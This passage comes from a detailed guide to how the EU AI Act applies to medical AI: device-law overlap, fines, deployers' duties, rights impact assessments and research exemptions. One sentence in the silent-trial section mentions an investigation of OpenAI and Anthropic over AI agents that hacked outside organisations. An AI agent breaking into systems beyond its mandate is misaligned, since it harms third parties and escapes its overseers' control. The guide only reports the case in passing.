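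Article 46 of the AI Act does not cover medical devices, which can use only the derogations in device law. Article 59 of the MDR lets a national authority permit a particular device without the normal assessment if its use is in the interest of public health or patient safety. If an influenza pandemic overwhelmed emergency departments, the maker of a triage program that qualifies as a device would apply under Article 59. The maker of a similar program that is not a device could use Article 46, but would gain little because it can assess the program itself without waiting in a queue.

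### One standard so far

CEN and CENELEC have published only one of the standards the Commission requested for the high-risk rules, EN 18286 (October 2026) on quality management. They are still developing the others, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

A firm should check that the Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal before relying on it, because publication of the standard alone gives no presumption of compliance. The legal effect of a citation is also slightly uncertain, because Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. Lawmakers evidently expect standards to cover both, because their new paragraph in Article 40(2) mentions a presumption for both sections.

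Device makers already use EN ISO 13485 for quality management and EN ISO 14971 for risk management. Both support compliance with device law but give no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, doesn't give one either, though firms sometimes advertise it as proof of readiness.

The new paragraph in Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and product law "without undue delay", but sets no delivery date. Joint standards would help device makers more than EN 18286 does, because one set of tests could satisfy both laws. Until they exist, each device maker and its notified body must agree on what counts as adequate evidence.

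### Where the cost estimates come from

Most published estimates of the Act's costs go back to one report for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the yearly cost of five requirements for a firm starting from nothing:

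| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Compliance would cost about €29,000 before certification, or about 17% of the assumed development cost. Certification would add €16,800 to €23,000, bringing the total to between €46,000 and €52,000. The study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

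These figures have led to very different cost estimates. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission put the cost of an average high-risk system at only €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Its estimate was low partly because it assumed that firms would do some of the work anyway. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned the same year that a small firm could have to pay up to €400,000, which is roughly the study's highest price for a new quality system plus a year's maintenance.

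Neither headline estimate fits the maker of version A. The firm already has a quality management system and would pay only to extend it. But the study's €2,763 for training data would cover little of the cost of collecting the 3,200 additional patient records that the firm may need for its minority group. The estimates also predate the final Act and leave out the cost of the clinical evidence that device law requires and the income lost while waiting for a notified body.

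*MDR-Reform*, by the trade association Pharma Deutschland, gives a potential saving of €3.3 billion a year in its headline. That figure covers the whole device reform, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it does not show what the overlap between the AI Act and device law costs.

### Supervision and fines

The national authority that supervises medical devices normally also enforces the AI Act for those devices, although a member state can appoint another. Financial supervisors generally enforce it for insurers' pricing systems. Whichever authority the member state has chosen for listed uses enforces it for Version B.

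The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Medical devices are an exception and stay with national authorities. If such a company sold version B as a non-device, the AI Office would supervise the company, while a national authority would supervise the health authority using the system. There is no exception for devices built into a very large online platform or search engine. On the article's wording, the AI Office would supervise the provider of a symptom checker inside one of these services even if the checker was a medical device.

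An equality body can also request the relevant documentation from the supervisory authority if it suspects that version A misses heart failure in patients from an ethnic minority. The authority must obtain the documentation from the firm if necessary.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and the percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover:

| Breach | Large companies | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|---|
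| Banned practices | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower | Whichever is higher |
| Duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower | Whichever is lower |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | Whichever is lower | Whichever is lower |

The relief for small mid-caps is new. A device maker with 600 staff and a turnover of €120 million previously risked a fine of up to €15 million for breaching a provider's duties, and now risks up to €3.6 million. The maximum for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million is €60,000, not much more than the 2021 study's estimate for bringing one system into compliance and certifying it. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is a stronger deterrent for such a firm.

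Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. A public hospital that builds its own triage software may therefore face a fine in one country but not in another.

### The dispute over Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, which includes the MDR and IVDR. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems under Section B, which includes aviation and vehicle law. The substantive requirements apply to those systems only when the EU writes them into the relevant product law.

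The Commission proposed reforming the MDR and IVDR in December 2025. According to the European Parliament, the reform aims to reduce regulatory burdens on manufacturers. One clause would move both regulations to Section B. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this would make device rules the primary framework.

Parliament tried to make this change sooner through the Digital Omnibus. Its position of March 2026 would have moved every law in Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by a Portuguese technology institute. The Council wanted to keep medical devices under both sets of rules and largely prevailed in the deal of 7 May. In the final text, lawmakers moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

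The health committee's vote has reopened the question. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the committee adopted its position, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the text largely retains the Commission's proposal. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, the German testing association, warned of exemptions from the AI Act. The committee therefore appears to have kept the move to Section B. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the Council defended the opposite position seven months ago.

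The move would change much of version A's legal position:

| Subject | Current law (Section A) | After a move to Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment by a notified body | Required | Still required under device law |
| Requirements on data, logging and human oversight | Apply directly | Apply only as far as device law includes them |
| Hospitals' duties as deployers | Apply directly | No longer apply directly |
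| Reports of fundamental rights breaches | Required under Article 73 | Not required by the AI Act |
| Fines for breaching high-risk duties | Article 99 of the AI Act | National penalties under device law |

Article 2(2), which lists the provisions that still apply to high-risk systems under Section B, does not mention the bans in Article 5. On a literal reading, a class III device would escape the ban on manipulating patients, while a class I app, which is not high-risk, would still be covered. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, so manufacturers should assume that the bans will still apply.

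The wording also leaves doubt about emergency triage devices, which are high-risk both as products and as listed uses. A provider could argue that Article 2(2) removes the duties attached to both classifications. A supervisory authority could reply that the listed use is a separate ground for high-risk status. The answer would decide whether a public hospital still has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a device.

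### Duplication or lost safeguards?

MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance. In its view, adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar" but increases paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology. It wants products to be assessed only once, under device law.

Much of that route already exists, since the AI Act provides for one assessment and one technical file. The association has a stronger case when it complains about the remaining overlap. Notified bodies need another designation, joint standards are missing, and a firm may have to report the same event under two laws.

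MedTech Europe's claim that the AI Act adds no protection is wrong. Device law has no close equivalent of the Act's rules on training data and logging, and it does not require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee an AI system. The association's own *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published during the omnibus negotiations, lists data governance, logging and human oversight among the safeguards that Parliament's approach would leave "intact". Under Section B, they would remain so only if the Commission wrote them into device law.

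Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, argued the opposite when Parliament was considering the same move in the omnibus. According to its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Replacement obligations would depend on later legislation and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would cover.

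This overstates the immediate loss. A notified body would still examine version A, and the firm would still have to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and report deaths. But the concern about later legislation is justified, as a comparison with machinery shows. When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to add rules that reflect the AI Act's main requirements, ensure a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. They explained in recital 42 that the deadline was meant to avoid a legal gap.

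The Commission's device proposal is weaker. It would only require future rules under Article 5(8) of the MDR to take the AI Act's requirements into account, according to the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). The association rejects this wording because it would allow lower standards. It also wants the article to mention human oversight and deployers' duties. Copying the machinery model would not fully meet these demands, because that model also omits deployers' duties.

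Health Action International therefore has the better argument about the Commission's text, unless the committee's changes or later negotiations strengthen the text. A clause like the one for machinery, with deployers' duties added, would address most of the concern about safeguards and still give manufacturers one law to follow. Its effect would depend on the technical detail. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expects common specifications to play an important part in regulating AI devices, and the Commission would have to write those too.

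### What Article 2(13) could change

Article 2(13) provides a more limited way to reduce duplication where device law already protects people equally well. The Commission must use it by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers granted by lawmakers. These acts may not lower the overall level of protection.

The Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and the duties in Articles 17 to 25. Risk management for physical safety is a likely candidate because the MDR already covers it thoroughly, and quality management is another. Limiting the rules on data or logging would be much harder to justify. The Commission cannot use this power to remove deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 27 or the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

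Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not take effect until February 2028, leaving manufacturers about six months to adjust. If the Commission misses its deadline, the duties apply in full.

If medical devices moved to Section B, these acts would not apply to them, because Article 2(13) covers only products under Section A. For now, the Commission has to prepare exemptions from duties that would largely stop applying directly under its own device proposal.

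### What a manufacturer can do now

The maker of version A should plan to meet the AI Act in full by August 2028. If it prepares for Section B and the reform stalls, it could have no certificate for its product. If it prepares for Section A and the reform passes, most of the work will still be useful, because device law requires a safe, accurate product and the Commission would draw on the AI Act when writing the new rules.

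Work on data should come first because it takes longest. Whatever the law requires, the firm needs results for each patient group to know whether its model works. Logging is also worth building in early, since adding it to a finished product may mean redesigning and retesting the software.

The firm can keep one technical file and add an index that links each AI Act requirement to the evidence for it. If lawmakers move the requirements into device law, the firm can update the index without rewriting the evidence. It can also compare its existing quality system with EN 18286 and fill the gaps without buying a separate certificate.

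It should also ask its notified body several questions in writing:

- Has an authority checked the body against the relevant parts of Article 31?
- When will it apply for designation under the AI Act, and for which technology codes?
- Will it accept AI evidence before the remaining standards are available?
- What will happen to an assessment in progress if its interim power ends or the law changes?

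The firm does not yet need to pay for final wording of a joint declaration of conformity, or for separate procedures for duties that Article 2(13) may limit. It can decide on both once the Commission has published its delegated acts and the Council has taken a position on the device reform.

The provider of version B has no reason to wait if its software is not a device. Its duties start to apply in December 2027, and moving the MDR and IVDR to Section B would not affect them.

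## Using a high-risk system in a hospital, insurer or health authority

A hospital, insurer or health authority that uses a high-risk AI system is a deployer and has its own duties under the AI Act. Several of these duties apply only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a hospital that gives its doctors version A, the heart failure model, has fewer duties than a health authority that uses version B to allocate home monitoring.

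These duties start on the same dates as the provider's, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices. The exception for older systems also covers deployers, so a private hospital can keep using an old copy of version A without taking on these duties if the design stays the same and the system is not intended for public authorities.

### Duties for every high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 26* first requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions limit version A to adults with a recent blood test, the hospital could block the score for everyone else, which would be a much stronger measure than a memo reminding doctors of the limit.

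The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's signature to disregard a score lacks authority, and a nurse with no time to check scores lacks support. The hospital can otherwise organise the work as it likes.

To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Version A uses the hospital's own records, so this duty falls largely on the hospital. Suppose the hospital takes over a clinic whose doctors record diagnoses only as free text, which the model does not process. Those patients will look healthier than they are, and the hospital should convert their records before it relies on their scores.

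Deployers must monitor the system as the instructions describe and pass relevant information to the provider. Two situations require more:

- If the hospital has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay.
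- If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it has to follow the provider's reporting rules itself, including the deadlines.

A hospital therefore needs a plan for working without the system. After a year with version A, a ward may have stopped using the checklist that the model replaced.

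The duty to report incidents is broader for hospitals than for device makers. The maker of version A reports a death only under device law. Article 26(5) has no such exception for deployers, so on a literal reading the hospital must also report the death to the AI Act authority. That authority often supervises medical devices too, so one report may be enough.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The article refers to workers who will be "subject to the use" of the system, which clearly covers nurses whose performance is assessed by software. It is less clear whether it covers doctors who only read version A's scores, but telling them too is the simplest way to avoid a dispute.

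Insurers subject to governance rules in EU financial services law can rely partly on their existing procedures. They meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and keep the logs with the records they must already keep under the same law.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added Article 26 to the subjects the Commission must issue guidelines on, but set no deadline for the Article 26 guidelines.

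### Training staff

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, already applies to every AI system a hospital uses, including those that are not high-risk. Lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development" of it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures should take account of what staff already know and the people they will use the system on.

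According to the European Commission, companies do not need external training, certificates or a designated AI officer to satisfy Article 4. A hospital could probably comply with a short course that explains what version A predicts and shows some of the cases it missed.

That course may not be enough for the doctors who oversee version A. Lawmakers left Article 26(2) unchanged, so the people assigned to oversight must still be competent. The hospital could give all staff the basic course and then test those doctors on past cases, including some with wrong scores.

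### Duties that apply only to listed uses

The table compares three deployers. It assumes that version A is only a medical device and has no listed use.

| Duty | Hospital using version A | Health authority using version B | Private insurer using AI to price health cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow instructions, oversee, control input data, monitor, keep logs, report incidents (Article 26(1) to (6)) | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly through financial services rules |
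| Inform workers (Article 26(7)) | Yes, if they are subject to its use | Yes, if they are subject to its use | Yes, if they are subject to its use |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register the use in the EU database (Article 49(3)) | No | Yes | No |
| Tell people that the system is used on them (Article 26(11)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | No | Yes, unless other EU law gives this right | Yes, unless other EU law gives this right |

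The amended *Article 27* requires a rights assessment only for systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", meaning those with a listed use. A hospital that uses AI to read brain scans does not owe the assessment unless the system also has a listed use, such as emergency triage. Two recent guides for clinicians describe the duty too broadly. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, include it among the duties for high-risk systems such as diagnostic imaging tools. Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, apply it to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk medical AI.

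Article 26(8) forbids public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires registration only for systems connected with Annex III, so the ban can sensibly apply only to those. Otherwise, a public hospital could not use version A, whose provider never had to register it. Agkatsev and colleagues advise users of medical AI to check that a system is registered, but most devices will not be in the database.

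Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights but do not have to register their use of it. A private hospital that provides public services and uses triage software, for example, must do the assessment but has to register only if it acts on behalf of a public authority.

### Notice and explanation

A health authority using version B must tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The authority should write to everyone the system scores, because patients who do not get a place on the programme may otherwise never learn that a model ranked them.

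Without that notice, few people could use the right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

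BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not set that test, but it is a sensible way to judge whether an explanation is "meaningful". A letter telling a patient "your score was too low" would fail. If it told her instead that she ranked 900th for 170 places, mainly because her file showed no hospital stay in two years, she could point out that she had been in hospital abroad.

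The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to meaningful information about decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 therefore matters most where a person makes the final decision using a score, as in version B. Article 86 does not help a patient whose doctor relied on version A, although data protection law and national law on patients' rights may.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 49 either. But as with incident reports, the better reading is that nobody owes these duties until the high-risk rules apply.

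### A fundamental rights impact assessment for version B

The health authority must complete the assessment before it first uses version B. Article 27 requires the authority to describe the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the people affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs.

Suppose the authority scores 20,000 people with heart failure every month. The programme has 1,000 places, and each patient keeps one for six months, so about 170 places become free each month. A panel of nurses confirms who gets them. These details cover the process and the frequency. The authority would also state that it plans to use the system for two years.

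Article 27 sets no method for rating harms. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers that is not official guidance, offers one. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. This suits version B, because an average would let good data security offset unequal access to care. The ratings below are invented to show how the method could work.

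| People affected | Likely harm | Right at stake | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who rarely see a doctor | Too little on file, so they score too low and miss a place | Access to health care | High | High | Reserve some places for referrals by doctors and community nurses |
| Ethnic minorities | The model misses more of those who need monitoring | Non-discrimination | Medium | High | Compare scores with later admissions and deaths for each group |
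| People with dementia or no internet connection | They get a place but cannot use the equipment | Rights of older and disabled people | High | Medium | Offer telephone calls or home visits |
| Everyone scored | Someone uses the scores for another purpose, such as insurance | Data protection | Low | High | Restrict and record access to the scores |

To check the second row, the authority needs data on ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. The new Article 4a(2) allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, but does not require them to look for such bias. One of its conditions is that no other party may receive or access the data, so the authority should plan to do this analysis itself rather than send the records to the software firm.

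Oversight has to cover people who did not get a place. If the nurses review only the 170 at the top of the list, they will never see anyone the model has missed. They could also examine 100 randomly chosen patients from lower down each month. If 3% of the patients lower down needed monitoring as much as the people who got it, the sample would contain three of them on average, and would contain none in only about one month in twenty. The authority could then offer them a place and look for what their records have in common.

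The assessment must also describe internal governance and complaint mechanisms. For version B, the authority could let patients and their doctors request a review by a clinician who does not see the score, with an answer within ten working days. The authority should also name who can suspend the system and specify what would trigger a suspension, such as a set number of successful complaints from one group.

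The authority will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale processing of health data. Under the original Article 27(4), the rights assessment had to complement that document. The amended version lets the authority refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. It can reuse the descriptions of the data and processing, the privacy risks and the security measures. It may have to write new text on who loses access to care, how the nurses oversee the system, and how patients can complain about not getting a place.

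The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* on dpdenxarxa.cat, a Catalan website for data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments. An authority describes the project, the AI system and the organisations involved once, then decides separately whether each assessment is needed. It can use this structure now, but will eventually have to submit its results on an official form. The European Commission was still collecting comments on that form in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice available in November 2026.

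The authority sends the completed form to the supervisory authority, but does not need its approval to start. It must also put summaries of the findings and the data protection assessment in the EU database, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The database is public for health uses, so patient groups can read the summaries. This is a stronger check than notification alone, provided the summaries mention harms as well as safeguards.

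The authority must update the assessment if any of its elements changes, for example if the number of places is halved. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider. A neighbouring region could reuse the description of the software, but would need its own analysis if it had more remote villages or fewer nurses.

### When a hospital becomes the provider

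Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital group that offers version A under its own logo therefore becomes a provider, but its contract with the original firm can divide the duties differently. Retraining version A on local patient data would usually be a substantial modification if the firm's assessment had not covered it. Choosing an alert threshold within the range given in the instructions is ordinary use.

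A health authority that also used version A's scores to allocate places in the home-monitoring programme would become the provider, because an unforeseen change of purpose counts as a substantial modification. The separate rule on changed purposes would not apply, because version A is already high-risk.

This kind of change is easy to make with a general chatbot. Suppose an emergency department subscribes to one that its maker sells for drafting text and answering questions. A doctor writes a standing instruction for the chatbot to sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency from the nurses' notes, and the department adopts the instruction for every shift. The hospital has given the chatbot a new purpose without altering the model. Emergency triage is a listed use, and Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, so the hospital is now the provider of a high-risk system as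 well as its deployer.

Before using the tool, the hospital would have to meet all of a provider's duties, from testing it on different groups of patients to registering it. The tool is probably also a medical device, because it assesses individual patients' symptoms. The exemption for in-house devices is unlikely to apply, since companies already sell triage software.

The hospital needs help with much of this work from the company behind the chatbot. Article 25(2) requires the company to provide that help unless it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the company does so in its terms of use, the hospital could have all of a provider's duties without the help it needs to meet them.

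The hospital might instead demand the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires of suppliers, because that paragraph has no such exception. The company would reply that this reading makes its exception worthless, and that it never agreed to supply a triage tool. The think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) warns that modifications can draw companies that work outside high-risk areas into other organisations' compliance work, and calls for clearer limits on their obligations. Until those limits are set, a hospital that cannot get the documentation should buy a certified triage tool instead.

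It is harder to classify the use when a nurse pastes one patient's notes into a chatbot on her own initiative. A single use looks more like misuse than a new intended purpose. If half the department does it and managers know, a supervisory authority could reasonably conclude that the hospital has adopted the tool. Agkatsev and colleagues place the ultimate responsibility for using medical AI on physicians, but the AI Act defines the deployer as the body under whose authority people use the system. The hospital therefore needs a written rule on which tools staff may use with patients.

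### How prepared hospitals are

Dennstädt and colleagues report that only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed for an EU-commissioned study felt ready for the Act's obligations. Respondents worried about the cost and practical work of complying. The figure reflects how ready they felt rather than actual compliance, so some hospitals that felt ready may have overlooked duties, while others may have feared duties they do not have. It also predates the postponement, which gave hospitals more time, and it covers only hospitals, not health authorities.

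Dennstädt and colleagues recommend starting with an inventory of every AI system in the hospital and its risk class, and they describe this as mandatory. Article 26 does not require an inventory, but a hospital can hardly assign overseers or keep logs for systems it does not know it has. A list based on purchase records would include version A but could miss the triage chatbot, which the hospital bought as an office tool. The person compiling the list should also ask each department what it uses AI for.

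## Deciding whether a research project is exempt

A hospital that lists its AI systems will usually find some that only its researchers use. The AI Act excludes much of this research through two provisions with different limits. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, even if the aim is a commercial product. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

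Version C, the heart failure model that runs only inside a university study, is initially exempt under both provisions. It can lose those exemptions as the team moves from old records to current patients, often without changing the code.

### A research system or a development activity

Article 2(6) exempts a system, while Article 2(8) exempts an activity. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call these the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption. A finished model that a university uses for years to study a disease could fall under Article 2(6), and a company's unfinished diagnostic tool could fall under Article 2(8) as long as it stays in the laboratory.

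Only Article 2(8) has the exception for real-world testing. Recital 25 follows the same pattern in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, where the caveat about such testing comes directly after the sentence on product-oriented research. Read literally, the Act therefore lets a purely scientific system run in a working hospital without approval. A supervisory authority could dispute that reading if the system affected patients, since its purpose would then no longer be purely scientific.

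Neither exclusion removes duties under other laws. Under Recital 25, all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and applicable EU law. A study of exempt software may still need ethics committee approval and a lawful basis for using health data, and in some cases it may also have to comply with the MDR.

### "Put into service", "sole purpose" and "output"

A provider puts a system into service by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or by starting to use it itself, for its intended purpose. That purpose can be research. A university that finishes version C and starts using it to study heart failure has put it into service only for scientific research, so the Article 2(6) exemption still applies.

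The words "sole purpose" apply both to developing the system and to putting it into service. In one example from Meszaros and colleagues, a university buys a company's tool for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The tool is not exempt, because the company developed it for diagnosis. In another, a team starts building a melanoma detector for patients but finishes it purely as a research tool. It is unclear whether this detector is exempt. The literal wording does not exempt it, which Meszaros and colleagues consider illogical.

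The melanoma case matters less than it seems because a tool that its maker intends only for research would not normally be high-risk, even without an exemption. Such a tool has no medical purpose and will rarely have a use listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the drug industry association EFPIA similarly believes that the high-risk rules would not govern most uses of AI in medicines research even if neither exclusion applied. That conclusion serves EFPIA's interests, but it is consistent with how the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose.

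Suppose researchers want to know whether a certified product their university has purchased misses disease in teenagers, whom its instructions exclude. Article 2(8) does not exempt the study because the product is already on the market, and Article 2(6) does not because its maker did not build it for research. As a deployer, the university would have to follow the instructions that its study deliberately departs from. An authority has little reason to pursue an audit of old records that affects no patient, but the Act does not exempt such an audit.

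A research-only label does not by itself make a system exempt either. Agkatsev and colleagues mention icobrain, a commercial program for monitoring brain scans. When they wrote, its brain tumour module was intended for research only. That label shows how customers may use the module, but whether Article 2(6) exempts it also depends on what the company developed it for.

Many academic projects have a similar difficulty, because funders may require researchers to partner with a company or share results with industry. Meszaros and colleagues write that a public or private setting may be an indication, but the test is whether the activity is exclusively scientific. EU law has no single definition of scientific research. A university that hopes to license version C to its partner should not rely on Article 2(6), but it can rely on Article 2(8) until someone releases the model or tests it in real-world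 conditions.

The word "output" appears only in Article 2(6), as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows. It covers an exempt system's predictions, so a team can publish what version C revealed about the causes of admission without bringing the model under the Act. But if a doctor uses one patient's score to change that patient's treatment, the output no longer serves only research.

### Questions to ask in order

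A research team can work through these questions, and should repeat them whenever the protocol, the partners or the users change:

1. Did the developer build the system only for scientific research, and will the team use it only for that? If so, Article 2(6) exempts it.
2. If not, has anyone already placed the system on the market or put it into service? If so, the project cannot use Article 2(8), and the ordinary rules for that system apply.
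3. If nobody has released it, will the project test it for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation? If not, Article 2(8) exempts the work.
4. If the project will do so, is the system high-risk? If it is, the team needs approval under Article 60 or a place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the work. A medical device must also follow the MDR's rules on clinical investigations.

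The Act does not require approval to test a system in real-world conditions if the system is not high-risk. A team could therefore test version D, the regional forecasts, with hospital planners without asking the supervisory authority.

### Version C from old records to routine use

The table shows how the answers change as the project develops. The middle column applies if the university's only aim is science, and the last column applies if it also wants to develop a product.

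| Stage | Article 2(6), research only | Article 2(8), product in development |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study | Exempt | Exempt |
| Silent running in a hospital | Probably exempt | Uncertain |
| Trial that affects care | Doubtful, so assume not exempt | Not exempt |
| Public release of the code | Probably exempt if offered only for research | Depends on how and for what purpose the team releases it |
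| Routine use by a health authority | Not exempt | Not exempt |

#### Retrospective study

The team trains version C on the records of 50,000 former patients and checks its predictions against what happened to them. Nobody uses the scores for care, and the team does the work on the university's own computers. The study is exempt even if the team hopes to develop a product, so the team does not yet need to decide whether research is the sole purpose.

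#### Silent running in a hospital

The team now connects the model to a hospital's live records. Each night the model scores the patients seen that day and stores the results in a research database that no doctor can open. Researchers often call this a silent trial. It can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as blood results that arrive after the model has produced its score.

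According to Meszaros and colleagues, whether running an AI system in a hospital counts as real-world testing depends on the system's intended purpose. If the team designed the system to support treatment, running it there may amount to testing it for that purpose, even if no clinician sees the output. If the team is checking only hardware, data transfer or resistance to noise, the work may still be development.

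There is a reasonable argument, though, that a silent trial is not real-world testing. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose". Version A is meant to inform a doctor, and in a silent trial it informs nobody. Some safeguards for real-world tests, such as the right to have a prediction disregarded, would also have nothing to apply to.

That argument is risky for a team collecting evidence to certify version A. The definition also refers to gathering reliable data and verifying that the system meets the Act's requirements, which this team would be doing. It does not require that anyone see the output. A purely scientific study has a stronger case, because Article 2(6) has no exception for real-world testing and the study does not aim to verify compliance.

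Treating the silent trial as real-world testing would weaken the study scientifically, because every patient would have to consent. Suppose 10,000 patients visit the hospital and 1,000 of them later need admission. If 70% of the other 9,000 agree to take part but only 50% of the sicker 1,000 do, the study keeps 6,300 patients who don't need admission and 500 who do. The admission rate in its data falls from 10% to about 7%, and the study loses half of its most important cases.

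The protocol should also cover what happens if a researcher notices an alarming score. Calling the ward may be right, but the model then influences care and the trial is no longer silent. The team should agree with the ethics committee in advance on who may look at individual scores and when they must act.

In EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission text reposted on a Cypriot website, the European Commission promises to prioritise guidance on both exclusions, especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and devices. It does not appear to have published this guidance by early December 2026. An investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations may also clarify Article 2(8), although the case is outside health (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*,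 2026). Until the exclusions are clarified, a team that wants to certify its model should describe the silent trial to the supervisory authority and ask for its view in writing.

#### Trial that affects care

In the next study, doctors at half of the participating clinics see the scores and can change treatment in response. The team compares admissions between the two groups of clinics. If the team is developing a product, the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies, because the study tests the model for its intended purpose in real-world conditions.

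The university should assume that the trial is not exempt, even if it has no product in mind and could argue that it put the model into service only to answer a scientific question. The doctors have a different purpose, which is to treat their patients, and Meszaros and colleagues place a system outside the scientific-use exemption once it is deployed in practical applications such as diagnosis. A low score could also lead to the wrong treatment whether or not the trial is academic.

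The same applies if a health authority tests the model by using it to allocate places in its home-monitoring programme. Randomising the trial would make it good research, but the model's scores would still determine who receives a service.

#### Public release of the code

When the team publishes its results, it posts the code and the trained model in an open repository, as journals and funders increasingly expect. Meszaros and colleagues describe placing on the market as offering a system to someone else in the EU, whether for payment or free of charge. They worry that sharing a model freely with public bodies and charities could make researchers with no commercial intent subject to the full Act.

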